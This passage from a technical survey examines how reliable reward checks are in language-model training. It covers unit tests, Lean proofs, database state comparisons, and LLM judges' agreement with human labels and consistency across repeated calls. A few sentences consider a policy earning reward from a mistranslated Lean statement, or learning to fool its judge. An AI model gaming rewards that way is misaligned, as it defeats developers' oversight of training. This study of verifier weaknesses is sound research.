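| Model in the agent | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | J | Issues with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.57% | 50.20% | 0.39 | 9.21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.91% | 66.76% | 0.53 | 7.11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.12% | 76.47% | 0.51 | 5.49% |

The last column is a strict standard, since one error among more than 130 patches is enough to fail. J is more relevant to training, and by that measure the agent with the most error-free issues is the worst of the three. Its tests reject half of all correct patches. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. The short test suites for MBPP and HumanEval mostly err by accepting wrong code, while model-written tests often err by rejecting correct code.

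Some of these errors are disagreements about unstated requirements. In one issue, the web server Caddy failed to start when a setting listed several network addresses. The test that GPT-5.6-sol wrote didn't check the order of the addresses, but the official tests do, so it accepted a patch that they reject. It also required an error message when the setting was empty, so it rejected a patch that they accept. The issue mentions neither the order nor the empty setting. The test accepted 49.1% of the patches labelled correct for this issue, but those labels depend partly on behaviour that the issue doesn't specify.

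### Proofs of the wrong statement

Unit tests check only a sample of a program's behaviour, whereas a formal proof covers every case of a statement. People and models can write proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Its kernel, a small trusted program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. String matching against a reference proof would not work, because two valid proofs may look completely different, and one invalid step can make a proof wrong even if the rest matches the reference.

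The kernel checks that a proof proves the formal statement it was given, but translating the intended problem into that statement can change the problem. For example, subtraction on natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that $n^2 - 2n + 1$ is never negative, and the translation treats every quantity as a natural number. The statement is then trivial, because no natural number is negative, and a policy can earn the reward without using the fact that the expression equals $(n-1)^2$. Lean's subtraction rule can also make a true statement false. $(a - b) + b = a$ fails for $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, where the left side is 3, so no policy could earn the reward for proving it.

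In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) found many such faults in five widely used sets of Lean problems. One translation omitted the condition that a vector space has finite dimension, which the theorem needs. Another problem asked for an inequality and the cases in which the two sides are equal, but its formal version kept only the inequality. In a third, the assumptions contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed.

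The automatic checks produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions of these sets, which together contain about 10,000 problems. An error rate can't be calculated from these counts, because many versions share the same problems and some warnings are false alarms. For 398 of the findings, the program also produced a formal certificate of the fault, such as a counterexample to the statement.

The translation matters even more when a model does it during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates the policy's answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong.

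### Comparing a database before and after

An agent's task may be to change a record, such as moving a dental appointment from Tuesday to Thursday. A string match can check that its final message reads "Your appointment is now on Thursday", but the agent might write that without changing anything. A state check compares copies of the clinic's database from before and after the rollout. It can require that the appointment now has Thursday's date and that no other record has changed. It accepts any sequence of actions that leads to this result, and it catches an agent that books a second appointment and leaves the first in place.

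In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used state checks in Agent World Model. This is a collection of 1,000 simulated applications, such as shops and calendars, with ten tasks each. GPT-5 wrote the applications, their databases and a checking function for each task. The function queries both copies of the database and returns the changed records and the expected changes. GPT-5 also served as the judge.

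Wang and colleagues compared three ways of turning this material into a reward. In the first, the judge received only the trajectory (the record of the agent's actions and the application's responses). In the second, code alone computed the reward from the database changes and the agent's final answer. In the third, the judge received both the trajectory and the code's results. They trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and tested them on three outside benchmarks. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, τ²-bench simulates customer service conversations, and MCP-Universe uses real online tools. All scores in the table are percentages. The two τ²-bench columns show how often a model succeeded in a single attempt and in at least one of four attempts.

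| Model | Reward | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench, one attempt | τ²-bench, four attempts | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Untrained | 54.92 | 15.83 | 34.89 | 6.15 |
| | Judge only | 51.92 | 15.65 | 35.97 | 6.70 |
| | Code only | 55.66 | 14.93 | 32.01 | 6.15 |
| | Judge with code | 64.50 | 22.57 | 43.89 | 6.70 |
| 8B | Untrained | 53.83 | 26.44 | 50.72 | 6.70 |
| | Judge only | 55.46 | 26.44 | 52.52 | 10.62 |
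| | Code only | 60.00 | 29.59 | 52.88 | 5.59 |
| | Judge with code | 65.94 | 33.45 | 55.40 | 11.17 |
| 14B | Untrained | 61.25 | 36.69 | 55.40 | 8.38 |
| | Judge only | 65.44 | 31.03 | 55.76 | 10.62 |
| | Code only | 65.04 | 29.50 | 53.60 | 8.38 |
| | Judge with code | 70.18 | 39.03 | 57.19 | 12.29 |

In the table, code alone beat the judge alone in 4 of the 12 comparisons: BFCLv3 at 4B and 8B, and both τ²-bench measures at 8B. It lost the other eight, including all four at 14B. These results only partly support Wang and colleagues' claim that the judge alone performed worst and that code alone improved on it. The combination was best in 11 comparisons and tied with the judge alone in the other, MCP-Universe at 4B.

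The combination was also the only reward that improved on the untrained model in every comparison. Code alone improved on it in five comparisons and the judge alone in eight. At 14B parameters, training with either one alone lowered single-attempt success on τ²-bench by more than 5 points.

The MCP-Universe scores are all multiples of 1/179, which suggests a test of 179 tasks. If so, the combination's lead over the judge alone at 8B is only one task. Its leads on BFCLv3 are larger, at 4.7 to 8.8 points over the next best reward, but the table gives no error ranges.

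Wang and colleagues describe a case that shows how the methods complement each other. An error misled the agent into creating a duplicate event and adding a session to it instead of to the intended event. The later actions succeeded, so a judge reading only the trajectory could easily have accepted the result. The database comparison showed that the intended event had not changed. With state differences, a judge no longer has to infer the outcome from a long series of success messages.

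In the other case, the agent tried to create a routine in a faulty application. The database looked the same before and after, so a strict check for a new record would have reported failure. The trajectory showed that the request had succeeded without needing a change, and the judge with both kinds of evidence accepted it. Rigid code gives the wrong result in such cases because it relies on the application working and on success always producing the expected change. In a sample of 100 of these applications, a model reviewer found bugs in 74, though many of the bugs affected only a few tools or unusual inputs.

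Language models wrote both the checks and the applications in these tests, so the results may understate what carefully tested code can do on a stable database. Code alone also gave only 0 or 1, while the combined reward gave 0.1 for partial completion, which may explain some of the combined reward's lead. Adding a judge also brings back inconsistency. When GPT-5.1 scored the same trajectories five times with the code's evidence, its verdicts differed on 9.2% of them.

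## How well do language-model judges agree with human labels?

Capable judges with a reference answer match human labels on roughly 90% to 95% of ordinary answers. On short factual answers, they err almost only by rejecting correct answers, but on long scientific ones they also accept many wrong answers. Without a reference, the same models are much less accurate. These percentages depend on the share of test answers that are correct, so a judge with 90% agreement may still reward most wrong answers.

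### From a prompt to a reward

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to improve how well models recall facts, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. For each rollout, the judge's prompt contains the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer. It also includes examples of answers to accept, including unusual phrasings, and of incomplete or contradictory answers to reject. The judge outputs 1.0 or 0.0, which is the reward. Exact match had produced only small gains because its rewards were too sparse.

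A rubric judge receives one criterion in place of the reference answer. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested two prompt templates for this in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* One asks for "yes" or "no" followed by a brief justification, and the other for a JSON record with a short explanation and the word "success" or "fail". Checking several criteria in one call is cheaper, but on long records of coding agents, every judge lost accuracy once a call included four or five criteria, often by ten points or more.

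Judges sometimes fail to return a readable verdict. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) limited replies to eight tokens in one test, and models that write out their reasoning first, such as Qwen3, never reached a verdict. The code that reads the verdicts therefore needs a rule for replies it can't parse. Peng and colleagues assign a random verdict when they measure accuracy, while NVIDIA's example gives a reward of 0.5.

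GRPO can treat a reward of 0.5 as full acceptance rather than a neutral score. Suppose the judge rejects seven of eight answers, which get 0, and its reply about the eighth is unreadable, so that answer gets 0.5. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes their scale, so the eighth answer receives an advantage of +2.65, the same as if the judge had accepted it. Calling the judge again or leaving that rollout out of the group avoids the problem.

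*CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a third label, "invalid", for policy answers that stop halfway, repeat themselves or refuse the question. General-purpose judges were poor at recognising these answers, though a simple script can find repeated text before the judge sees it.

### How 90% agreement can hide a lenient judge

Raw agreement is accuracy with human labels as the intended verdicts. As before, precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is 1 minus the false-negative rate. Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance:

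$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge accepted the same share of answers at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

Suppose people label 100 answers and find 90 correct and 10 wrong. Judge A accepts 88 of the correct answers and 8 of the wrong ones. Judge B accepts 81 of the correct answers and 1 of the wrong ones. Each judge agrees with the human labels on 90 of the 100 answers.

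| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 92% | 99% |
| Recall | 98% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 80% | 10% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Youden index J | 0.18 | 0.80 |

Judge A accepts 96% of all answers, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.868, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.868)/(1 − 0.868) = 0.24. Its precision is high only because the test contains few wrong answers. Early in training, a policy might get 20% of answers right. With the same error rates, judge A would then agree with people on 36% of answers, and 77% of the answers it rewarded would be wrong. Judge B would still agree with people on 90% of answers, but 31% of the answers it rewarded would be wrong.

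Kappa also depends on the share of answers that are correct. If half were correct, judge B's kappa would be 0.80 with the same error rates. The two error rates are therefore the most useful figures to report for training, but papers define them differently. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses a judge to detect lies and requires a false-positive rate of at most 15%. It defines this rate as the share of the judge's positive verdicts that people reject, which is 1 minus precision. Judge A's rate is 8% by that definition, so only the paper's additional requirement of a kappa of at least 0.70 would exclude it.

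### Judging against a reference answer

Li and colleagues built VerifyBench from 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with a reference answer. QwQ-32B answered them at length. Two annotators labelled each answer and another person reviewed the labels, with agreement scores of 0.88 to 0.92 between annotators. When judges saw the full answer and could write up to about 4,000 tokens, the most accurate general-purpose judge, Qwen3-14B, reached 91.1% accuracy, while the larger Qwen3-32B reached only 84.7%. The most accurate trained verifier in the same setting, xVerify-9B-C, reached 90.9%.

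The main results give accuracy and recall but no false-positive rates. Since 45% of the answers are correct, these figures imply that Qwen3-14B accepted roughly 11% of wrong answers and Qwen3-32B roughly 20%. The share of correct answers also differs by subject. The recall figures for physics are all multiples of 1/876, which suggests that 876 of about 1,000 physics answers were correct. If so, accepting every answer would give about 88% accuracy, slightly better than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 86.7%.

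Yang and colleagues checked their training judge against people on 200 short factual answers, half from before training and half from after.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 89% | 95% |
| Correct answers rejected | 11 of 56 | 5 of 64 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 of 44 | 0 of 36 |

Five other judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, also accepted none of the wrong answers. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy had not learned to fool the judge, since learning to do so should have produced false positives after training. The evidence is good but limited. If the true false-positive rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no false positives in 36 wrong answers is $(1-q)^{36}$, which stays above 5% for any rate up to about 8%. The answers were also single names or short phrases, which are easy to compare with an answer key.

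Accuracy is much lower on some benchmarks because they select difficult cases. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which is distinct from the other benchmark of that name, contains 2,000 human-labelled answers, half of them correct. Qwen3-32B judged 95.8% of these accurately, compared with 67.0% for the rule-based Math-Verify, which did well on numbers but little better than chance on text. A harder set contains 1,000 answers on which five strong judges had split three to two. Qwen3-32B, one of the five, scored 71.8% on this set. Only 29.1% of its answers are correct, so a judge that rejected every answer would score 70.9%.

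Liu and colleagues likewise discarded answers on which weaker judges agreed. On the rest, GPT-4.1 was 81.1% accurate and GPT-4o was 76.4% accurate. Error rates should be lower in a training run, which also contains many answers that are easy to judge. But a policy that is improving on hard questions may produce more answers on which weaker judges disagree.

### What changes without a reference

Yan and colleagues ran the same judges with the reference answer removed from the prompt. Accuracy fell by 5 to 19 points for 11 of the 12 models, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. Half the answers are correct, so J equals twice the accuracy minus 1, and Qwen3-32B's J fell from 0.92 to 0.58.

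*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) separated the two kinds of error. It used 755 questions about a type of solar cell, such as what the median efficiency of a group of devices was. Code computed each reference answer from a database of 45,441 device records, so the references are free of disagreement between annotators, though they are not human labels. Six systems wrote 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. The table also includes J.

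| Judge | Reference given | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | yes | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| | no | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-14B | yes | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| | no | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 17.0% | 7.3% | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| | no | 58.0% | 22.4% | 0.11 | 0.20 |

A judge that has the reference and its tolerance rule only has to find a number in a few sentences and compare it, whereas a judge without them would have to recall or recompute a statistic drawn from many papers. Giving Claude Opus 5.5 the passages that the answering system had retrieved raised its kappa only to 0.58, because a handful of passages isn't enough to compute a median over hundreds of records.

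With those passages, Claude's verdicts gave the systems an average accuracy of 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%, even though Claude rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones. These errors offset each other in the average, but they would still affect GRPO's comparisons between answers.

A reference helps most when there is essentially one right answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on wrong items. On one task, a reference answer raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. On another, the judge had to find factual errors in news summaries. A human-written reference summary didn't help (0.552, compared with 0.565 with no evidence), but the article itself raised balanced accuracy to 0.769. A good summary can leave out true information, so a judge that treats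 it as an answer key flags correct sentences as errors.

A reference can still help judges on open-ended tasks. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) compared 11 open judges and found that one way of using a reference raised average accuracy from 72.3% to 77.7%.

### Rubric items in research and coding tasks

Some rubric criteria contain the answer, such as "gives the melting point as 80 °C", so the judge's task is close to comparing the response with an answer key. Other criteria, such as "explains why the method fails", require more judgment.

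RuVerBench, the benchmark by Peng and colleagues, contains 2,458 such decisions. Each pairs one criterion with either a research report or the full record of a coding agent's work. Peng and colleagues took the criteria from existing benchmarks and removed about 6% as ambiguous or impossible to verify. A hired team and an internal group then labelled every item without seeing each other's labels or any judge's verdict. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of the items (kappa 0.81), and Peng and colleagues settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The scores in the table are balanced accuracies, averaged over four categories of criteria.

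| | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 1,615 | 843 |
| Share of criteria met | 39% | 83% |
| Average length in tokens | 7,100 | 49,400 |
| Hired annotators | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| Internal annotators | 93.6% | 86.2% |
| Best judge | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best judges are about as accurate as the human annotators on research reports. On coding records, the best judge's accuracy falls between those of the two human groups. Balanced accuracy is needed because a judge that marked every coding criterion as met would have 83% raw agreement but only 50% balanced accuracy. Only 145 coding criteria are unmet, an average of about 36 per category, so wrongly accepting one can change a category's score by more than a point. Ambiguous criteria were removed, so agreement could be lower on an ordinary, less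 carefully worded rubric.

Few studies check a judge on rollouts from the training run that uses it. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) checked its judge, GPT-OSS-20B, on 664 rubric items from 100 rollouts spread over training steps 20 to 200. The judge agreed with two of the paper's authors on 89.3% of the items, with a kappa of 0.76.

*D3-Gym* (Moussa, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge whether the output files of scientific programs were complete and plausible. The judge agreed with one of the authors on 48 of 52 cases (kappa 0.85). In all four disagreements, it rejected an output that the author had accepted. The reported recall of 0.87 implies that only about 22 of the outputs were bad, so a judge that wrongly accepts 12% of bad outputs could still have accepted none in this sample. *D3-Gym* used the judge to select tasks for a dataset, not to supply a training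 reward. A strict judge suits that purpose, since wrongly rejecting a task only makes the dataset smaller.

### Why judges accept too much or too little

A judge given a reference answer tends to reject correct answers that the reference does not cover. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found 66 overly strict verdicts and 5 overly lenient ones among 624 answers, mostly because the references were incomplete.

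Judges also reject answers that conflict with what they learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told judges to grade against the reference they received. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mainly because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. The drop nearly disappeared when the new reference agreed with what the judge had learned. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. An older judge used as a reward function could therefore penalise correct answers about recent events. This tendency might occasionally help when the answer key is wrong.

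Without a reference answer, a judge relies more on whether an answer seems plausible. In the solar-cell study by Han and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from a system that queried a database, but only 6% to 11% of those from systems that retrieved text. A faulty query can return a precise and believable number. When the judge could read the queries, it found mistakes such as a mean in place of a median, and it accepted 26.0% of the database system's wrong answers.

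*Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that asking the judge to solve the question first makes it more accurate on questions it can answer but less accurate on those it gets wrong, because it then grades responses against its own wrong answer.

On rubric items, Peng and colleagues found that judges wrongly accept responses when they treat partial evidence as enough. One criterion prohibited an assistant from quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to reveal a password-like key but cited the hidden rule against revealing it, and the judge accepted the response because the key stayed secret. Judges wrongly reject responses when they add requirements that the criterion does not contain.

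Whether a judge is too strict or too permissive can depend on the task and the prompt. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records and permissive on research reports. Changing the prompt can also affect accuracy unpredictably. An instruction to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding records by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Developers therefore need to measure how often a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects outputs on the training task, using the exact prompt it will have in training.

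### How reliable are the labels?

Human annotators sometimes disagree with each other, which limits how closely a judge can match their labels. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators labelled 90 model responses for violations of a rubric. They agreed with each other on 88.9% (kappa 0.76), and the judge agreed with them on 86.7% (kappa 0.71). With so few responses, a two-point gap is not evidence that the judge is worse than a person.

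Settling disagreements improves the labels, but it can favour the people who supplied them. In RuVerBench, whenever the two human groups agreed, their answer became the label. If both groups missed the same line in a 50,000-token record, a judge that found it would be marked wrong. The human scores in the table are therefore likely to be somewhat too high relative to the judges' scores.

Other studies treat a stronger model's verdicts as correct, as Chen and colleagues did when they measured the recall of their physics rules. This costs less than human labeling, but models can share errors. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, but each matched the human label in only 19 of 25 audited cases (76%). The audit targeted disagreements, so this figure probably understates their accuracy. Even where the two judges agreed, people disagreed with them in 5 of 23 cases.

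*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels on each of seven sets of graded scores. On one set, the labels placed 36.3% of items at levels 4 and 5, while none of the five judges placed more than 4.2% there. Using one of these judges as the reference for another would have hidden that both were harsher than the labels. Human labels also depend on how researchers process them. In one comparison, the judges scored 0.46 levels below the labels when the researchers rounded average human ratings to the nearest level, but the gap almost disappeared when they rounded down.

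## Does a judge give the same verdict when asked again?

On most answers a judge repeats its verdict almost every time, but on close cases the verdict can be nearly random. The chance that two identical calls disagree ranges from about 0.1% to more than 25% across studies, depending on the judge, the items and the settings. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this disagreement but often doesn't eliminate it. Published figures are hard to compare because papers use "flip rate" for at least three different statistics.

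### Why identical calls give different verdicts

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. For a set of possible verdicts, Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write this step as

$$p_T(i) = \frac{e^{a_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/T}}$$

where $a_i$ is the logit of verdict $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose a judge is grading the incorrect answer "0.5 mm", and the logits are 2.1 for "accept" and 2.0 for "reject". At a temperature of 1, the probability of "accept" is $1/(1+e^{-0.1})$, or 52.5%. Lower temperatures magnify the gap between the logits, so the probability rises to 73.1% at 0.1 and above 99.99% at 0.01. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest logit. If the logits were 3 points apart, the favoured verdict would already have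 a probability of 95.3% at a temperature of 1.

Many judges also write their reasoning before the verdict, and each sampled word can change what follows. The judge might write in one call that 0.5 mm is a thousandth of 0.5 m and reject the answer, then write in another that both values are 0.5 and accept it. Once the reasoning is written, the verdict is nearly certain, so a high probability on the verdict token doesn't mean that another call would give the same verdict.

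Li, Sleem and colleagues measured the consistency of two open models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 3 27B, as judges, running each setting with ten random seeds. They tested six temperatures and give detailed results for three (0.01, 1.0 and 3.0). In all 36 comparisons across these three temperatures, two models, three types of judging task and two datasets, judges that reasoned first had lower consistency scores than judges that answered directly. When Qwen chose the better of two answers on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preference labels, its consistency at a temperature of 1.0 was 0.96 without reasoning and 0.90 with it.

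Numerical differences on the server remain even at temperature 0, which should remove both kinds of randomness. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how they arise. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0 because rounding loses the 0.1, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes, which shifts the logits slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, this shift can change which one the model picks, and all the later text then builds on a different token.

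Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". A judge that writes several hundred words before its verdict has many more opportunities to diverge in this way than one that outputs a single label. Batches are one source of such differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and version of the graphics processors also changed responses, and that rounding differences early in a reasoning model's output could grow into different chains of thought.

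### Three statistics called "flip rate"

Suppose a judge accepts a particular answer with probability $q$ on each independent call. Two calls disagree if the first accepts and the second rejects, or the reverse, which has probability $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$. All $n$ calls agree with probability $q^n + (1-q)^n$, so the chance of at least one change is

$$1 - q^n - (1-q)^n$$

This chance rises with the number of calls, although the judge stays the same.

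| Chance of acceptance $q$ | Two calls differ | Five calls not unanimous | Ten calls not unanimous | Long-run share of minority verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 41% | 65% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 83% | 97% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 94% | 99.8% | 50% |

Wang and colleagues define the flip rate as the share of items with at least one dissenting verdict in five calls (the third column). Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, defines it as the share of pairs of calls that differ (the second column), and Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, as the share of verdicts outside the majority (the last column). With $q = 0.9$ on every item, the same judge would have a flip rate of 41%, 18% or 10% under these definitions. Ayyagari also reports the share of items whose verdict ever changes, calls this the "waver fraction", and warns that it is comparable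 only between studies with the same number of runs. Below, "flip rate" means the share of items whose verdict changes at least once over a stated number of calls.

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of calls on the same item that return the same verdict. Its expected value doesn't depend on the number of calls, which makes it easier to compare across studies. But like raw agreement with human labels, it depends on how common each verdict is. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, note that two raters who both use the same label 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of items by chance.

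Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa but allows more than two ratings per item:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_j p_j^2$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the average pairwise agreement and $p_j$ is the share of all verdicts that fall in category $j$. Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can handle missing ratings, and it can count a change from 4 to 5 as smaller than a change from 1 to 5. Values of alpha read like those of kappa, and researchers commonly treat 0.8 as the threshold for good reliability.

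### Repeated verdicts with sampling switched on

Wang and colleagues took 100 trajectories that an 8-billion-parameter agent produced during training in Agent World Model. Three judges scored each trajectory five times at their default or recommended temperatures, with the results of the database checks in the prompt. The first three rows of the table use two labels, "completed" and everything else. The last row uses all four of the judge's labels, which divide "everything else" into partial completion, agent errors and environment errors.

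| | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate over five calls | 9.2% | 18.0% | 23.7% |
| Pairwise agreement | 95.5% | 91.8% | 88.1% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.891 | 0.826 | 0.728 |
| Unanimous with four labels | 82.7% | 65.0% | 69.5% |

The first two rows also show how close the contested verdicts were. If five verdicts split four to one, four of the ten possible pairs disagree, and if they split three to two, six pairs do. The figures for GPT-5.1 imply that about 45% of its contested trajectories split three to two. With only about 100 trajectories, a measured flip rate of 9.2% is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 17%. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.1 is reliable enough for training, but whether it is also depends on how much the rollouts for one prompt differ in quality.

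Haldar and Hockenmaier found much lower consistency in three open models. They ran each judge three times with the same prompts and settings. On SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source article, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two conversations or declares a tie, the values were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen3-32B returned the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons, a flip rate of 38.7%. Additional runs barely changed alpha, which is expected because alpha compares ratings in pairs.

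Yagubyan made 50 calls for each of 29 pairs of answers, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict. The comparisons were deliberately difficult because both answers in each pair were good. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between calls, so some of the changes may come from a preference for whichever answer appears first rather than from random variation between identical calls.

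Developers can leave sampling on without knowing it. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) audited aisev, open-source software from Japan's AI Safety Institute for testing the safety of models. The code called its language-model grader without specifying a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, disagreement on individual items near the boundary between pass and fail reached about 50%, which a single run would not have revealed.

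### What remains at temperature zero

Tamba then set the temperature to 0 and repeated the test on seven borderline items. The verdicts on one or two of them still changed between runs, even when another setting restricted the model to its most probable token. The audit covered 690 calls, two providers and three tiers of model. Because Tamba chose borderline items, the result doesn't measure how often verdicts change on ordinary answers. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the temperature setting, so developers who use them as judges can't set it to 0.

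Ayyagari measured how often verdicts changed on complete benchmarks. Four judges on Google's cloud platform, all at temperature 0, compared answers from ten models with a fixed set of older GPT-4 answers to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard v0.1. Each judge repeated every comparison ten times. Two calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same comparison gave different verdicts 4.9% of the time on average. The rate was 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.6% for its successor, Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.13% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The platform may have returned some stored replies instead of running the judge again, in which case the true rates are higher. Ayyagari didn't isolate the cause, though numerical differences between batches are a plausible one.

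Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found a much higher rate with GPT-4.1 on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. Between two runs with identical instructions, 21.2% of the outcomes changed on average (95% interval 18.4% to 24.1%). The judge compared fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. It saw each pair in both orders and chose from five labels, ranging from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Yorke averaged the two verdicts and recorded the outcome as a win, tie or loss for GPT-4.1 mini. All runs took place on the same day, with a fixed model version and a temperature of 0.

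The overall scores in the three runs were close, at 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. Of the 105 outcomes that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 away from it, so most of the changes cancelled out. The average doesn't show these changes, much as it didn't show the offsetting errors in the solar-cell study.

The next table lists how often two identical calls disagree in each study. The published figures allow only a range for Yagubyan and a lower bound for Haldar and Hockenmaier.

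| Judge | Study | Temperature | Two calls differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ayyagari | 0 | 0.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ayyagari | 0 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | Wang and colleagues | default | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ayyagari | 0 | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ayyagari | 0 | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Wang and colleagues | default | 8.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Wang and colleagues | default | 11.9% |
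| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini | Yagubyan | 1 | 14% to 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yorke | 0 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Haldar and Hockenmaier | sampling on | at least 26% |

Even on a common scale, these rates can't be used to rank the judges, because the tasks differed. GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 has one of the highest rates, probably in part because its task was harder. The two models in Yorke's study were almost evenly matched, whereas many of Ayyagari's comparisons were between a recent model and a much older one. A single judge's rate can also vary widely between experiments. In a pilot in which Claude Haiku 4.5 compared a stronger and a weaker Gemini model on 80 prompts, two calls disagreed 2.9% of the time, over 20 times the rate in the main experiment. The cause is unclear because the two experiments differed in the answers compared, the number of prompts and the format of the verdict.

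### Which verdicts change?

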